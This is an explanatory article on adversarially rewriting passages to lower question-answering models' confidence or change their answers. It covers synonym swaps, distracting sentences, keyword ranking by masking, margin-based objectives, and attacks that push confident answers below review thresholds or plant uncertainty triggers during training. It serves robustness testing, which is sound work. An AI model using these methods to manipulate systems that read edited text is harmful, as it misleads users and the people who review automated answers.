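# Adversarial rewriting of passages to lower a question-answering model's confidence in the correct answer

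## Question answering over a passage, and what an adversarial edit is

A question-answering model takes a question and a passage and returns an answer. Adversarial rewriting tests such a model by changing a few words of the passage to make the model give the correct answer a lower probability or switch to a wrong one, while a person reading the changed passage would still answer as before. The model under test is called the *target model* (many papers say "victim"), and its *confidence* is the probability it gives to the correct answer.

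### A passage, a question and a span

Most of this research uses extractive question answering, in which the answer is a span of consecutive words copied from the passage. The standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. One of the passages defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall and highlighted "gravity". The highlighted span is the *gold answer*, and the sentence containing it is the *answer sentence*.

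The workers were told to write questions in their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the passage. As a result, a question often uses different words from the sentence that contains its answer. In a sample of 192 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled by hand, a third depended on recognising a synonym, such as "called" in the question for "referred to" in the passage. A model that does well on SQuAD should therefore already be able to handle synonyms.

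Extractive models do not compose an answer. They pick a first word and a last word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the arithmetic for BERT, a language model from Google that later became a common target for these tests. Question and passage go in as one sequence, and for each word *i* the network computes a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that depends on all the other words in the sequence. Training on question-answer pairs adds two more vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The probability that word *i* begins the answer is

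P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

with the sum running over every word of the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability of each possible last word. A span from word *i* to word *j* scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span that does not end before it starts. For "gravity", first and last word coincide.

A tester can attack the model by editing the answer sentence, because Tᵢ depends on the surrounding words. Changing "falls" to "drops", for example, alters the score of "gravity" without changing that word. A tester can also add a competing answer elsewhere in the passage, because the probabilities sum to one and the gold answer loses probability whenever another word's score rises enough.

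Rajpurkar and colleagues grade answers with two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to a gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Human annotators themselves disagreed over "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", so take the longer phrase as gold and the shorter as a model's prediction. EM is 0. For F1, the gold answer has four words once the article is gone, the prediction has two, and they share two:

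- precision, the share of predicted words that occur in the gold answer, is 2/2 = 1
- recall, the share of gold words that the prediction covers, is 2/4 = 0.5
- F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If a question has several gold answers, the highest F1 against any of them counts, and the dataset's score is the average over questions. Trivial disagreements between human answers account for most of the gap between human performance (77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the original test set) and a perfect score.

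Exact match (EM) can overstate the effect of an attack. If an edit changes a model's answer from "gravity" to "under gravity", EM on that question falls from 1 to 0, even though the answer is still correct. To avoid this, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, collect a failure on an answerable question only if the model's answer matches the gold answer exactly before the edit, and afterwards the model either gives an answer that shares no word with the gold answer or labels the question unanswerable.

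### Two conditions for an adversarial example

BERT reached an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for human readers on the leaderboard at the time. This average doesn't show whether a model works out what the passage means or only matches words in the question to words near the answer. Adversarial tests are meant to distinguish the two.

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, which is roughly the definition in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019). In work on images, the altered picture must also be numerically close enough to the original that people see no difference. A small edit to text may not go unnoticed in this way, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

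*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines an adversary as a function that takes a passage *p*, a question *q* and an answer *a*, and returns a new triple (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). The new triple must be close to the original and valid, meaning that a human would judge *a′* to be the correct answer to *q′* given *p′*. The paper leaves "close" undefined, and its meaning varies by method. A synonym swap changes a word or two, while an added sentence makes the passage longer but leaves every original word in place.

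Passage rewriting keeps the question and the answer fixed. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) leaves questions unchanged in its attack because they are short, and a small edit easily changes their meaning.

A valid edit must keep the answer correct, but it may change the passage's meaning in other ways. Deleting "drizzle" from the precipitation passage's list of examples would change what the passage says, though "gravity" would still be the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion for edits to prompts, counting a change as semantics-preserving if it neither alters the expected gold answer nor removes information that the question needs. For passages, *answer-preserving edit* is the more exact name.

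An edit can be invalid even if the answer's words stay in the passage. Wu and colleagues replaced SQuAD passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only those that still contained the annotated answers. Human annotators then checked 210 of the cases where an edit had turned some model's correct answer into a wrong one. They judged 86% valid. In the other 14%, people could no longer find the right answer either, so those errors are little evidence of a weakness in the model.

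### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can fail a valid test in two opposite ways. It is *oversensitive* if it reacts to a change that preserves the meaning, and *overstable* if it misses a change that alters the meaning. In Jia and Liang's example, an overstable model treats a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) study the same kind of fault, which they call undersensitivity, in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*.

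Synonym rewriting tests for oversensitivity. If "falls under gravity" becomes "drops under gravity" and the model no longer answers "gravity", it has reacted to a difference that wouldn't matter to a reader. Adding a *distracting sentence*, which resembles an answer to the question but isn't one, tests for overstability. If someone appends "Heat causes smoke to rise" to the passage and the model now answers "heat", it has failed to distinguish a sentence about precipitation falling from one that only has a similar structure.

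The terms are easy to confuse because in both tests the model's answer changes even though the correct answer stays the same. When the edit adds a distracting sentence, "overstable" describes how the model compares that sentence with the question, not whether its answer changes.

Jia and Liang chose to add sentences partly because reliable automatic paraphrasing was not yet possible in 2017. They point out that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Language models have since made rewording much easier. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase exam questions, alongside typos, stray spaces and other surface changes to the prompts. Across all their edits, 99.8% of the judged cases kept the crucial information.

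Oversensitivity persisted as models grew. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as a typo or a split word, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered it less, by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may even make questions easier by standardising their wording. These figures are only indirect evidence about passages, since the edits were made to exam prompts and nobody searched, as an adversary would, for the paraphrase that would hurt a given model most.

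Average accuracy can also hide the effect. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports that swapping easily confused words in science questions changed about fifty of each tested model's answers but left its average accuracy almost unchanged, because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

*Are you tough enough?* (2018) found that three models from before BERT both failed to recognise synonyms and overlooked changes in meaning. The experiment replaced the most influential word of each SQuAD question with either a true synonym or a near neighbour in an embedding space, which is a word used in similar contexts but not always with the same meaning, such as a different number. The models did worse with the synonyms than with the near neighbours, even though the synonyms preserved the question's meaning. Training data may be part of the cause. *Semantics Altering Modifications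 for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) concludes that models can in principle learn to handle small meaning-changing edits, but that the usual datasets contain too few hard examples of them.

A confidence score can have a similar defect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared methods for estimating a language model's confidence and found that almost all of them barely responded when the meaning of the model's answer changed. Scores taken directly from the output probabilities tended to respond more. In a test that relies on confidence drops, an unresponsive score would make a damaging edit look harmless.

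### Who makes such edits, and what they can see

Evaluators rewrite passages to test how far a benchmark score can be trusted. Developers do it to produce training examples, hoping that a model trained on rewritten passages will withstand new ones. Other people can edit text that a system will later read, including anyone with a Wikipedia account, the owner of a web page, or an employee who maintains the documents behind a company's chatbot. Such access matters more now that many language models answer from passages they fetch, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

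People who make such edits need not intend harm. The edits that Wu and colleagues took from Wikipedia were mostly copy-editing and elaboration, with some vandalism. They had little effect on average, with sixteen BERT-style models losing at most about 3% of their F1, and vandalism sometimes improved performance. On a harder set, which the researchers assembled from passages that the older models had got wrong, the share of GPT-4o's responses containing a gold answer fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. The location of an edit seems to have mattered more than its type. When models went from right to wrong on an answerable question, the answer sentence was unedited in 34.5% of cases, compared with 71.5% when they stayed right.

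A deliberate attack depends on what the attacker can learn about the target model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on this basis.

A tester who sees the *final answer only* (NIST's term is decision-based) learns just whether a rewrite changed the answer. If ten rewrites all leave the answer as "gravity", the tester can't tell which came closest to changing it. Jia and Liang's main method uses only the final answer. It tries up to five distracting sentences per question and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant adds one such sentence at random, without querying the model.

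With access to *answer probabilities* (score-based access), an attacker can measure the effect of each rewrite and use a search to improve it step by step. Another of Jia and Liang's methods does this to assemble strings of arbitrary words, which can take thousands of queries per question. Strings tuned against the model BiDAF cut its F1 to 4.8, but another model, Match-LSTM, still scored 58.4 on them, down from 71.4 on the original passages. Grammatical distracting sentences chosen against BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM's score to 32.7. An attacker who cannot query the target may therefore do better with readable text that works against many models than with an optimised string that works against one.

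A *gradient* measures how a tiny change in each input number would affect the model's output. Computing it requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. An attacker on an image classifier can use the gradient to adjust pixels directly. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker on text can only use the gradient to choose which replacements to try. NIST studies white-box attacks mainly because they expose the worst case.

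The first two levels are both called *black-box*, and papers use the label loosely. Cao and colleagues describe their attack as black-box and reliant solely on the model's final output, but their formulas require the probability of the gold answer, which a system that returns only text would not supply. Actual attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST cites an analysis of 100 adversarial examples that had reached a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead.

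The tester usually starts by choosing an objective, finding the answer sentence and ranking its words by their effect on the model. The tester then picks replacement words and searches for the combination that most harms the model's performance. After discarding versions that no longer support the answer or that read badly, the tester adds a distracting sentence if the method includes one, and measures how the model's answers changed.

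## Lower confidence or a wrong answer as the objective

Before searching for a rewrite, a tester has to decide whether it should lower the probability of the gold answer or make the model return a different answer. A rewrite often does both, but it can do either alone, and the choice determines which rewrites the search keeps.

### Computing the confidence

An extractive model gives every word one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. If the gold answer *a* runs from word *s* to word *e* of passage *c*, the confidence for question *q* is

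P(a | q, c) = P(start = s) × P(end = e)

With a start probability of 0.9 and an end probability of 0.8, for instance, the confidence is 0.72. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), which introduced BiDAF, selects the span with the largest product, and *QANet* (2018) does the same. BERT's sum of two scores ranks spans in the same order, since the logarithm of the product is

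ln P(a | q, c) = S·Tₛ + E·Tₑ − ln Z₁ − ln Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the denominators of the start and end formulas. Both are the same for every span in a passage, but they change when the passage changes. A tester who compares an original with its rewrite should therefore use probabilities and not raw scores. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, explain why: adding a constant to all the raw scores in a paragraph leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does nothing to keep two paragraphs on the same scale.

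A language model that writes its answer produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its confidence in a gold answer of *n* tokens is the product

P(a | q, c) = P(a₁ | q, c) × P(a₂ | q, c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, c, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

A tester can compute the probability of the gold answer even if the model doesn't generate it. The tester appends the gold answer to the prompt and reads off the model's probability for each answer token in turn, which is known as teacher forcing.

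Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores even when the model assigns a high probability to every token. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and ten give 0.35. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how facts in training data show up in model outputs, corrects for length by taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens. This gives 0.9 in both cases. When a model writes out its reasoning first, *LUMOS* places that reasoning between the question and the answer before computing the answer's probability.

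For a single question, length normalisation does not change which rewrite lowers confidence the most, because the gold answer has the same tokens before and after the edit and taking a root preserves order. It does change the size of the drop. If an edit lowers each of four token probabilities from 0.9 to 0.7, the plain product falls by 0.42 and the normalised figure by 0.20. Confidence drops from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

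Length matters more when a tester compares the gold answer with a longer or shorter rival. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured length bias on translation, summarisation and arithmetic problems. Longer outputs looked less certain with the plain product but tended to look more certain with two length-normalised measures, so normalisation had reversed the bias instead of removing it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends plain probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. That advice favours the plain product for most passage questions, because their answers are a few words long.

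### When the answer moves or occurs twice

Cao and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the gold answer at its original position. Their attack can replace "investigated" with "looked into", which shifts every later word by one place. If the answer comes after the edit, measuring at the old position would show a large drop in confidence simply because the answer had moved. Locating the gold span again after every edit prevents this error.

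Answers that appear more than once in a passage are harder to handle. Clark and Gardner give the question "Which British general was killed at Khartoum in 1885?" with a passage that mentions Gordon four times. Only one mention, in a clause about rebels killing him, answers the question. If an edit moves the model's choice from that mention to another, the model's confidence in the original mention drops sharply, but it still answers "Gordon".

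Clark and Gardner deal with repetition in training by adding up the start probabilities of all the mentions, and separately the end probabilities. A tester can multiply the two sums to get a confidence for the answer's text. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two mentions of a one-word answer, so that each has a start probability of 0.5 and an end probability of 0.5. Either mention alone scores only 0.25, but the sums are both 1 and so is their product. (The product slightly flatters the model, because it also counts the long span that starts at one mention and ends at the other.)

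Adding up the model's confidence across all mentions of the answer is consistent with EM and F1, which compare words and ignore their positions. However, it gives full credit to a model that has switched from the supporting sentence to an irrelevant mention of Gordon. A tester who wants to know whether the model still uses the evidence should report its confidence in the supporting mention separately.

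### Two objectives, and why a search needs a graded score

Let V(c) be the set of acceptable rewrites of passage *c*, meaning those that preserve the answer and read naturally. The two objectives are then:

- *lower confidence*: choose c′ in V(c) so that P(a | q, c′) is as small as possible
- *wrong answer*: find c′ in V(c) for which the most probable answer is not *a*

Minimising the probability of the correct answer is the same as maximising the confidence drop, P(a | q, c) − P(a | q, c′), because the original passage fixes the first term. Some studies of retrieval-augmented generation use a ratio of probabilities instead of a difference.

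A tester who only wants a wrong answer still needs the model's probabilities to find one. For example, four successive edits might lower the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.47 and finally 0.38, when another answer overtakes it. The top answer stays the same through the first three edits, so only the probabilities show that the search is making progress. Jia and Liang's search for strings of arbitrary words uses a similar graded score, the expected F1 calculated from the model's probabilities.

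*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often a search for edits causes wrong answers than a single edit does. The target was Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers and returns probabilities instead of text. The study tested twelve kinds of edit, from synonym swaps to inserted commands. On a sample of 465 pairs, each combining a question with one kind of edit, a single proposed edit turned 13.1% of correct decisions into wrong ones. A full search, in which a language model saw the scores of earlier edits before proposing new ones, did so for 43.2%.

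Part of that gain comes from having more attempts. Attacks that finished within 24 queries, roughly one round of proposals, already reached 29.0%. The remaining 14 points came from later rounds, which added both feedback and more attempts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. These rates also don't carry over to rewording, since synonym substitution flipped only 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, even with a search.

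A search can combine both objectives. Hu and colleagues rank candidates first by whether the answer is wrong and then by how far the probabilities have moved. They stop once the answer is wrong by a clear margin, so that it is less likely to revert when the same request is sent again. Cao and colleagues rank rewrites only by the drop in confidence and stop when it passes a threshold, but they report results in EM and F1, which may not fall when confidence does.

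### The margin decides whether the answer flips

The following numbers are invented. Any probability not shown belongs to other answers.

| | Gold answer, before → after | Best rival, before → after | Model's answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.03 → 0.30 | still correct |
| Passage B | 0.52 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.44 | wrong |

The edit to passage A lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer by 0.35 but doesn't change its answer. The edit to passage B lowers confidence by only 0.11 but makes the model answer incorrectly. Ranking edits by confidence drop would therefore put the edit to A first, while counting wrong answers would put the edit to B first.

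The model returns the gold answer as long as no other answer has a higher probability. It is enough to check the strongest rival, so the deciding quantity is the margin

m(c) = P(a | q, c) − max P(b | q, c), taken over all wrong answers b

A positive margin means a correct answer and a negative margin a wrong one. An edit reduces the margin by whatever the gold answer loses plus whatever the best rival gains, so the answer flips when

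loss of the gold answer + gain of the best rival > m(c)

In passage A the sum is 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62, compared with an initial margin of 0.92. In passage B the sum is 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15, compared with an initial margin of 0.12.

A gold answer with a probability above 0.5 remains the model's prediction, because all other answers together have less than 0.5. Below 0.5, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is spread. A gold answer at 0.20 is still the prediction if the other 0.80 is spread over dozens of spans, none above 0.10. An attack that only weakens the gold answer can reach this point without changing the prediction. Adding a sentence that introduces one strong wrong answer may then change it.

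If the gold answer occurs several times, the margin should use its strongest single mention, because an extractive model chooses one span and doesn't add up the mentions. Other correct wordings, such as "under gravity" for "gravity", should not count as rivals. Comparing whole answers can mislead when a language model always writes its most probable next token. Such a model goes wrong at the first point where a token leading to a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, even if the complete gold answer has the higher product of token probabilities.

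For some models, the strongest alternative to the correct answer is "no answer". *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) describes how extractive models usually learn to abstain by treating "no answer" as a span, located at a special token in front of the question, and scoring it against the real spans. Tran and Kretchmar exploited this by adding a sentence that resembles the question but contains an obvious negation. One such sentence, added to a passage about the rivers of California, names a body of water "found to the not east". Many models returned no answer even though the original text still contained the correct one. The average F1 of three models on answerable questions fell from 83.3 to 29.7, compared with 55.4 for an ordinary distracting sentence.

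### When a drop matters without a flip

In a system that acts on the model's confidence, the edit to passage A can do more damage than the edit to passage B, even though it seems harmless when judged only by the model's answer.

Suppose a service answers automatically when the confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise abstains or asks a person. It answers the question about passage A before the edit but not afterwards, when the confidence is 0.60. Passage B started at 0.52, so the service doesn't answer its question automatically before or after the edit, and users never see the flipped answer.

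Hu and colleagues list lowering the model's confidence as a separate goal for an attacker, who may want to overload the reviewers instead of getting a wrong answer through. They tested Jev with a threshold of 0.8 on questions that it had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Without an attack, 99.4% of its answers stayed above the threshold and none was wrong. Under attack, 41.3% fell below it and would have needed human review. Of the answers still above it, 23.5% were wrong, or 13.8% of all attacked requests. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of wrong automatic answers to 7.9%, but the service could then automate only 37.7% of requests. The attacks were selected to produce wrong answers, so the extra work for reviewers was a by-product. An attacker who aimed for it directly might cause more.

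Confidence also matters when a system reads several passages and returns the highest-scoring answer. If the model gives a wrong answer from another passage with a confidence of 0.70, the edit to passage A is enough to make the system return that wrong answer, even though the model still answers correctly from passage A.

Clark and Gardner found such misrankings without any attack. Asked "Who was Warsz?", their model correctly picked "nobleman" from one paragraph but gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie" from a paragraph about people born in Warsaw. They trace the problem partly to the arbitrary scale of raw scores and partly to training on paragraphs that always contain an answer, which lets a model do well enough by choosing any phrase of the right type. When the ranking is this fragile, a small drop in confidence in the correct answer can change which answer ranks first.

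### Wrong answers given with high confidence

Thresholds protect a service only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, examined whether this holds for readers of altered passages. They tested BERT and a version of BiDAF that represents words with an older language model, ELMo. The passages came from SQuAD and from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. The alterations were of three kinds:

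- *characters*: replace a quarter of the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which a person cannot tell apart from the originals
- *words*: replace a quarter of the words, chosen at random, with their nearest neighbours in an embedding space
- *paraphrase*: run every sentence except the answer sentence through an automatic paraphraser

None of these alterations changed the gold answer. BERT made 1,732 errors on the original SQuAD passages. It made 4,028 with altered characters, 2,981 with altered words, and 1,766 with paraphrases.

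The types of alteration differed in how confident the models were in their errors, as well as in how many errors they caused. For models trained on clean text, altered characters caused the most uncertainty, presumably because they turn familiar words into unknown ones. After training on altered passages, the models made the most high-confidence errors on passages with altered words. Wu, Arendt and Volkova conclude that someone who wants a model to be confidently wrong should change words.

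However, some of the confident errors may come from passages that no longer made sense. In a sample of 100 altered passages, two annotators found that word replacement had kept the meaning in only 65% of cases, compared with 83% for paraphrasing. One replacement turned "microscopic conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops".

The study also measures confidence differently, without reference to the gold answer. Its formula is

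confidence = 1 − (H(start) + H(end)) / 2

where H is the entropy of the start or end probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one word and 1 means it is spread evenly over the passage. A model that puts everything on a wrong answer gets a confidence of 1, while its confidence in the gold answer is 0. The entropy measure can therefore identify confident errors, but it can't serve as the objective for an attack on the gold answer.

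The confidence measure also depends on how the leftover probability is distributed. In a 100-word passage, the most likely start and end words might each have a probability of 0.6. If one other word has the remaining 0.4 in each case, the confidence is 0.85. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over the other 99 words, it is 0.45. This dependence affects the study's finding that BERT was less confident in its errors than the ELMo-based model. The BERT software gave only the probabilities of the chosen start and end words, so the researchers assumed that the rest was spread evenly. That assumption gives the lowest confidence the known figures allow, and may account for part of the difference.

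In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Jev and similar models small arithmetic decisions on a web page and added a comment containing a false claim. They sorted the results by correctness and confidence. Jev 1.13 got 1,365 tasks right without the comment, and its results on those tasks with the comment were as follows.

| Outcome after the false comment | Comment states a false result | Comment misinterprets the numbers |
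|---|---|---|
| Correct, probability the same or higher | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Correct, probability lower | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Wrong, confidence below 0.8 | 15.2% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, confidence 0.8 or more | 46.2% | 42.6% |

Of the wrong decisions, 75.3% had a confidence of at least 0.8 when the comment stated a false result, and 67.1% did when it misinterpreted the numbers. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have accepted all of these errors. The comments asserted falsehoods outright, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a synonym swap would produce a confident error. The four outcomes still apply to any rewriting test, and they separate cases that a single success rate would merge. For example, the edit to passage A belongs in the second row and the edit to passage B in the third.

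### Justified and unjustified drops

A drop in confidence is a fault if the rewritten passage supports the answer as well as the original did. If the edit removes the evidence or makes it less clear, a good model should become less confident.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova's example of a successful attack shows how easily a test can confuse a model's error with the loss of information needed to answer the question. In a further experiment, they found the five words in each passage whose removal most affected the model's confidence, then had the paraphraser avoid those words. BERT's F1 on 1,000 questions fell from 89.96 to 84.55, a larger drop than unguided paraphrasing had produced. One question was "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" The original passage says that Demaryius Thomas led the team with 105 receptions, while the paraphrase has him "leading a team of 1,304 yards and six touchdowns".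 The model wrongly switched its answer to Emmanuel Sanders, but the paraphrase had deleted the 105 receptions that the question asked about.

The method is likely to produce rewrites that delete the evidence for the answer. Wu, Arendt and Volkova note that many of the influential words also occur in the question, and the paraphraser has to leave these words out. The evidence survives if the paraphraser uses a synonym, but not if it drops the phrase. A search that rewards large confidence drops will tend to select rewrites that drop the phrase, because deleting the evidence is an effective way to lower confidence.

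Invalid edits are common even when the method is supposed to exclude them. Hu and colleagues kept 5,586 of 7,802 edits after checking whether the original answer was still correct. Human evaluators judged that 79.1% of Cao and colleagues' rewrites preserved the answer.

Even a perfect check that the gold answer is still right is only enough to show that a flip to another answer is an error. It doesn't show whether a drop in confidence is unjustified. Suppose an edit changes "falls under gravity" to "is thought to fall under gravity". A reader would still answer "gravity", but the passage now expresses doubt, so somewhat lower confidence is appropriate. To judge a drop, a tester also needs to know how sure people are. The tester could have several people answer from both versions and compare how often they agree. Wu, Arendt and Volkova used agreement among SQuAD's annotators as a stand-in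 for human confidence, though only for the original questions. They found that when the model made errors, it was generally confident even where the annotators had disagreed.

A model can also have the opposite fault, staying confident when its confidence should drop. Clark and Gardner's model gave high scores to phrases of the right type even when the paragraph contained no answer. Such a model would score well on a test that only rewards stable confidence. Including some edits that remove the answer, and checking that confidence falls, would expose the fault.

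### Attacks on calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

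*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) aims to damage the calibration of image classifiers without changing any predicted label. Its underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. For a correct prediction, this gap is the margin defined above, which an attacker seeking a wrong answer would push below zero. The attack proposes a small change to the image and keeps it only if the gap shrinks and the label stays the same. It stops when the gap is below 0.01 or the attempts run out.

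On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, the attack lowered a ResNet classifier's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.052 to 0.540, while accuracy stayed at 0.881. Half of the attacks needed no more than about 43 queries. Raising confidence was harder than lowering it. For images that started at around 90% confidence, a ten-point increase took 36.5 queries on average, compared with 8.5 for a ten-point decrease. The most damaging variant lowered confidence on correct predictions and raised it on incorrect ones, which produced an ECE of 0.606.

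Others have applied the idea beyond images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses the same margin and fixed label to attack networks that classify the nodes of a graph, altering the graph's connections instead of pixels. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) tampers with language models during training so that a trigger in the prompt changes their uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attack the confidence a language model states in words, which can fall a lot without the answer changing.

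None of these four attacks rewrites a passage, but the same objective would apply to rewriting: minimise the margin while keeping it above zero. Keeping it above zero would probably be harder with text, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas swapping a single word may shift the probabilities enough to change the answer. If such a rewrite succeeded, EM and F1 would stay the same, and only a comparison of the probabilities before and after would reveal its effect.

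## Finding the words the model relies on

A SQuAD passage has 137 tokens on average, which is more than a tester can practically try changing, so most attacks start by selecting a few words. Cao and colleagues based their choice of words on an experiment with BERT and the older BiDAF, two models that were common targets in 2022.

### Answering from shared words

Cao and colleagues edited only the answer sentence and always kept the words of the gold answer. They sorted the other words that the sentence shares with the question into named entities, content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) and function words (such as "the" and "in"). They then removed one kind at a time, or kept that kind and removed the rest of the sentence.

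One question is "In what city is the Moscone Center located?" The answer sentence is "The annual NFL Experience was held at the Moscone Center located in San Francisco." Removing the shared content words, "was" and "located", leaves a clumsy sentence that still places the Moscone Center in San Francisco. Keeping only those words and the answer gives "was located San Francisco".

| Answer sentence | BERT, change in F1 | BiDAF, change in F1 |
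|---|---|---|
| Without shared content words | −16.71 | −24.46 |
| Only shared content words | −1.81 | +4.28 |
| Only shared content words, shuffled | +2.94 | +10.46 |
| Without shared entities | −4.17 | −6.27 |
| Only shared entities | −15.90 | −18.03 |
| Without shared function words | −3.18 | −3.55 |
| Only shared function words | −22.34 | −22.72 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that both models answer mainly by matching keywords and pay little attention to how the words relate. The results do show that the models can often find the answer without grammar or word order, but the scores for shuffled text are inflated because they are the best results among several random orders.

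It is less clear what the models do with an intact sentence. BERT still had an F1 of about 71.5 without any of the shared content words, so it had other ways of finding the answer. A person asked for a city would also pick "San Francisco" from "was located San Francisco", because it is the only city there. The models succeed on stripped sentences partly because SQuAD's questions allow this kind of guessing. Guessing can't explain all of their success, since it was equally possible when only entities or function words remained, and F1 then fell much further.

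Some of the 16.71-point loss may also be justified, because removing shared words can delete the evidence, as the paraphrase of the Broncos passage did. Removing "located" in the Moscone example leaves the evidence intact.

### From the answer sentence to a list of keywords

Cao and colleagues look for words to replace only in the answer sentence. In support of this, BERT's F1 rose by 2.87 points when it received the answer sentence alone, and Wu and colleagues likewise found that harmful Wikipedia edits tend to touch that sentence. The selection has four steps:

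1. Find the sentence that contains the gold answer. If annotators marked several spans, use the one that most of them chose, or else the first.
2. Replace pronouns with the names they stand for, so that "his patented motor" becomes "Nikola Tesla's patented motor".
3. Set aside the words of the answer itself.
4. Of the remaining words, keep each noun, verb, adjective or adverb whose base form also occurs in the question. "Falls" in the passage matches "fall" in the question.

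Resolving pronouns let the attack work on more questions but did not make it stronger. Without that step, the attack produced 9,374 rewritten SQuAD passages instead of 9,559, and BERT's F1 on them was slightly lower, at 50.39 compared with 50.87.

The fourth step is so strict that 40.9% of the rewritten SQuAD passages used against BERT contained no keyword edit, only an added distracting sentence. This is unsurprising, since SQuAD's question writers were told to use their own words. On TriviaQA, the share was 23.9%.

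Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Deceiving question-answering models*, argue that an attack is weaker if it searches only the sentences related to the answer. Their method, QA-Attack, considers every word of the passage, so it can also handle yes-or-no questions, which have no answer span to locate. However, it has many more words to rank.

### Scoring a word by masking it

To decide which keyword to edit first, Cao and colleagues replace each one in turn with a mask symbol and measure how much confidence the model loses. The importance of word *xᵢ* is

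Iᵢ = P(a | q, c) − P(a | q, c with xᵢ masked)

Suppose the question is "Who designed the old railway station?" and the answer sentence is "Anna Berg designed the old station in 1902." The keywords are "designed", "old" and "station". With invented numbers, and a confidence of 0.90 on the original passage, the scores might be:

| Masked word | Confidence after masking | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| designed | 0.55 | 0.35 |
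| station | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| old | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The attack would edit "designed" first. The negative score for "old" means that the model became slightly more confident without it.

A high score suggests where to try a replacement, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the model. With "designed" masked, Berg might have bought the station or demolished it, so a careful reader would also be less sure.

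An important word can still be a poor target if it has no synonym or the model handles its synonyms well. One ranking method, PWWS, allows for this by multiplying the masking score by the effect of the word's best replacement. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared PWWS with other rankings in attacks on text classifiers. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the lexical database HowNet, PWWS raised the success rate from 92.3% to 95.1%, but it also raised the average number of queries from 344 to 1,300.

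Deleting a word is the main alternative to masking it. Deletion can change the answer's position in the passage, so the tester has to locate the answer again afterwards. Yoo and colleagues compared the two rankings across 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source, and found that their success rates never differed by more than 1.6 points.

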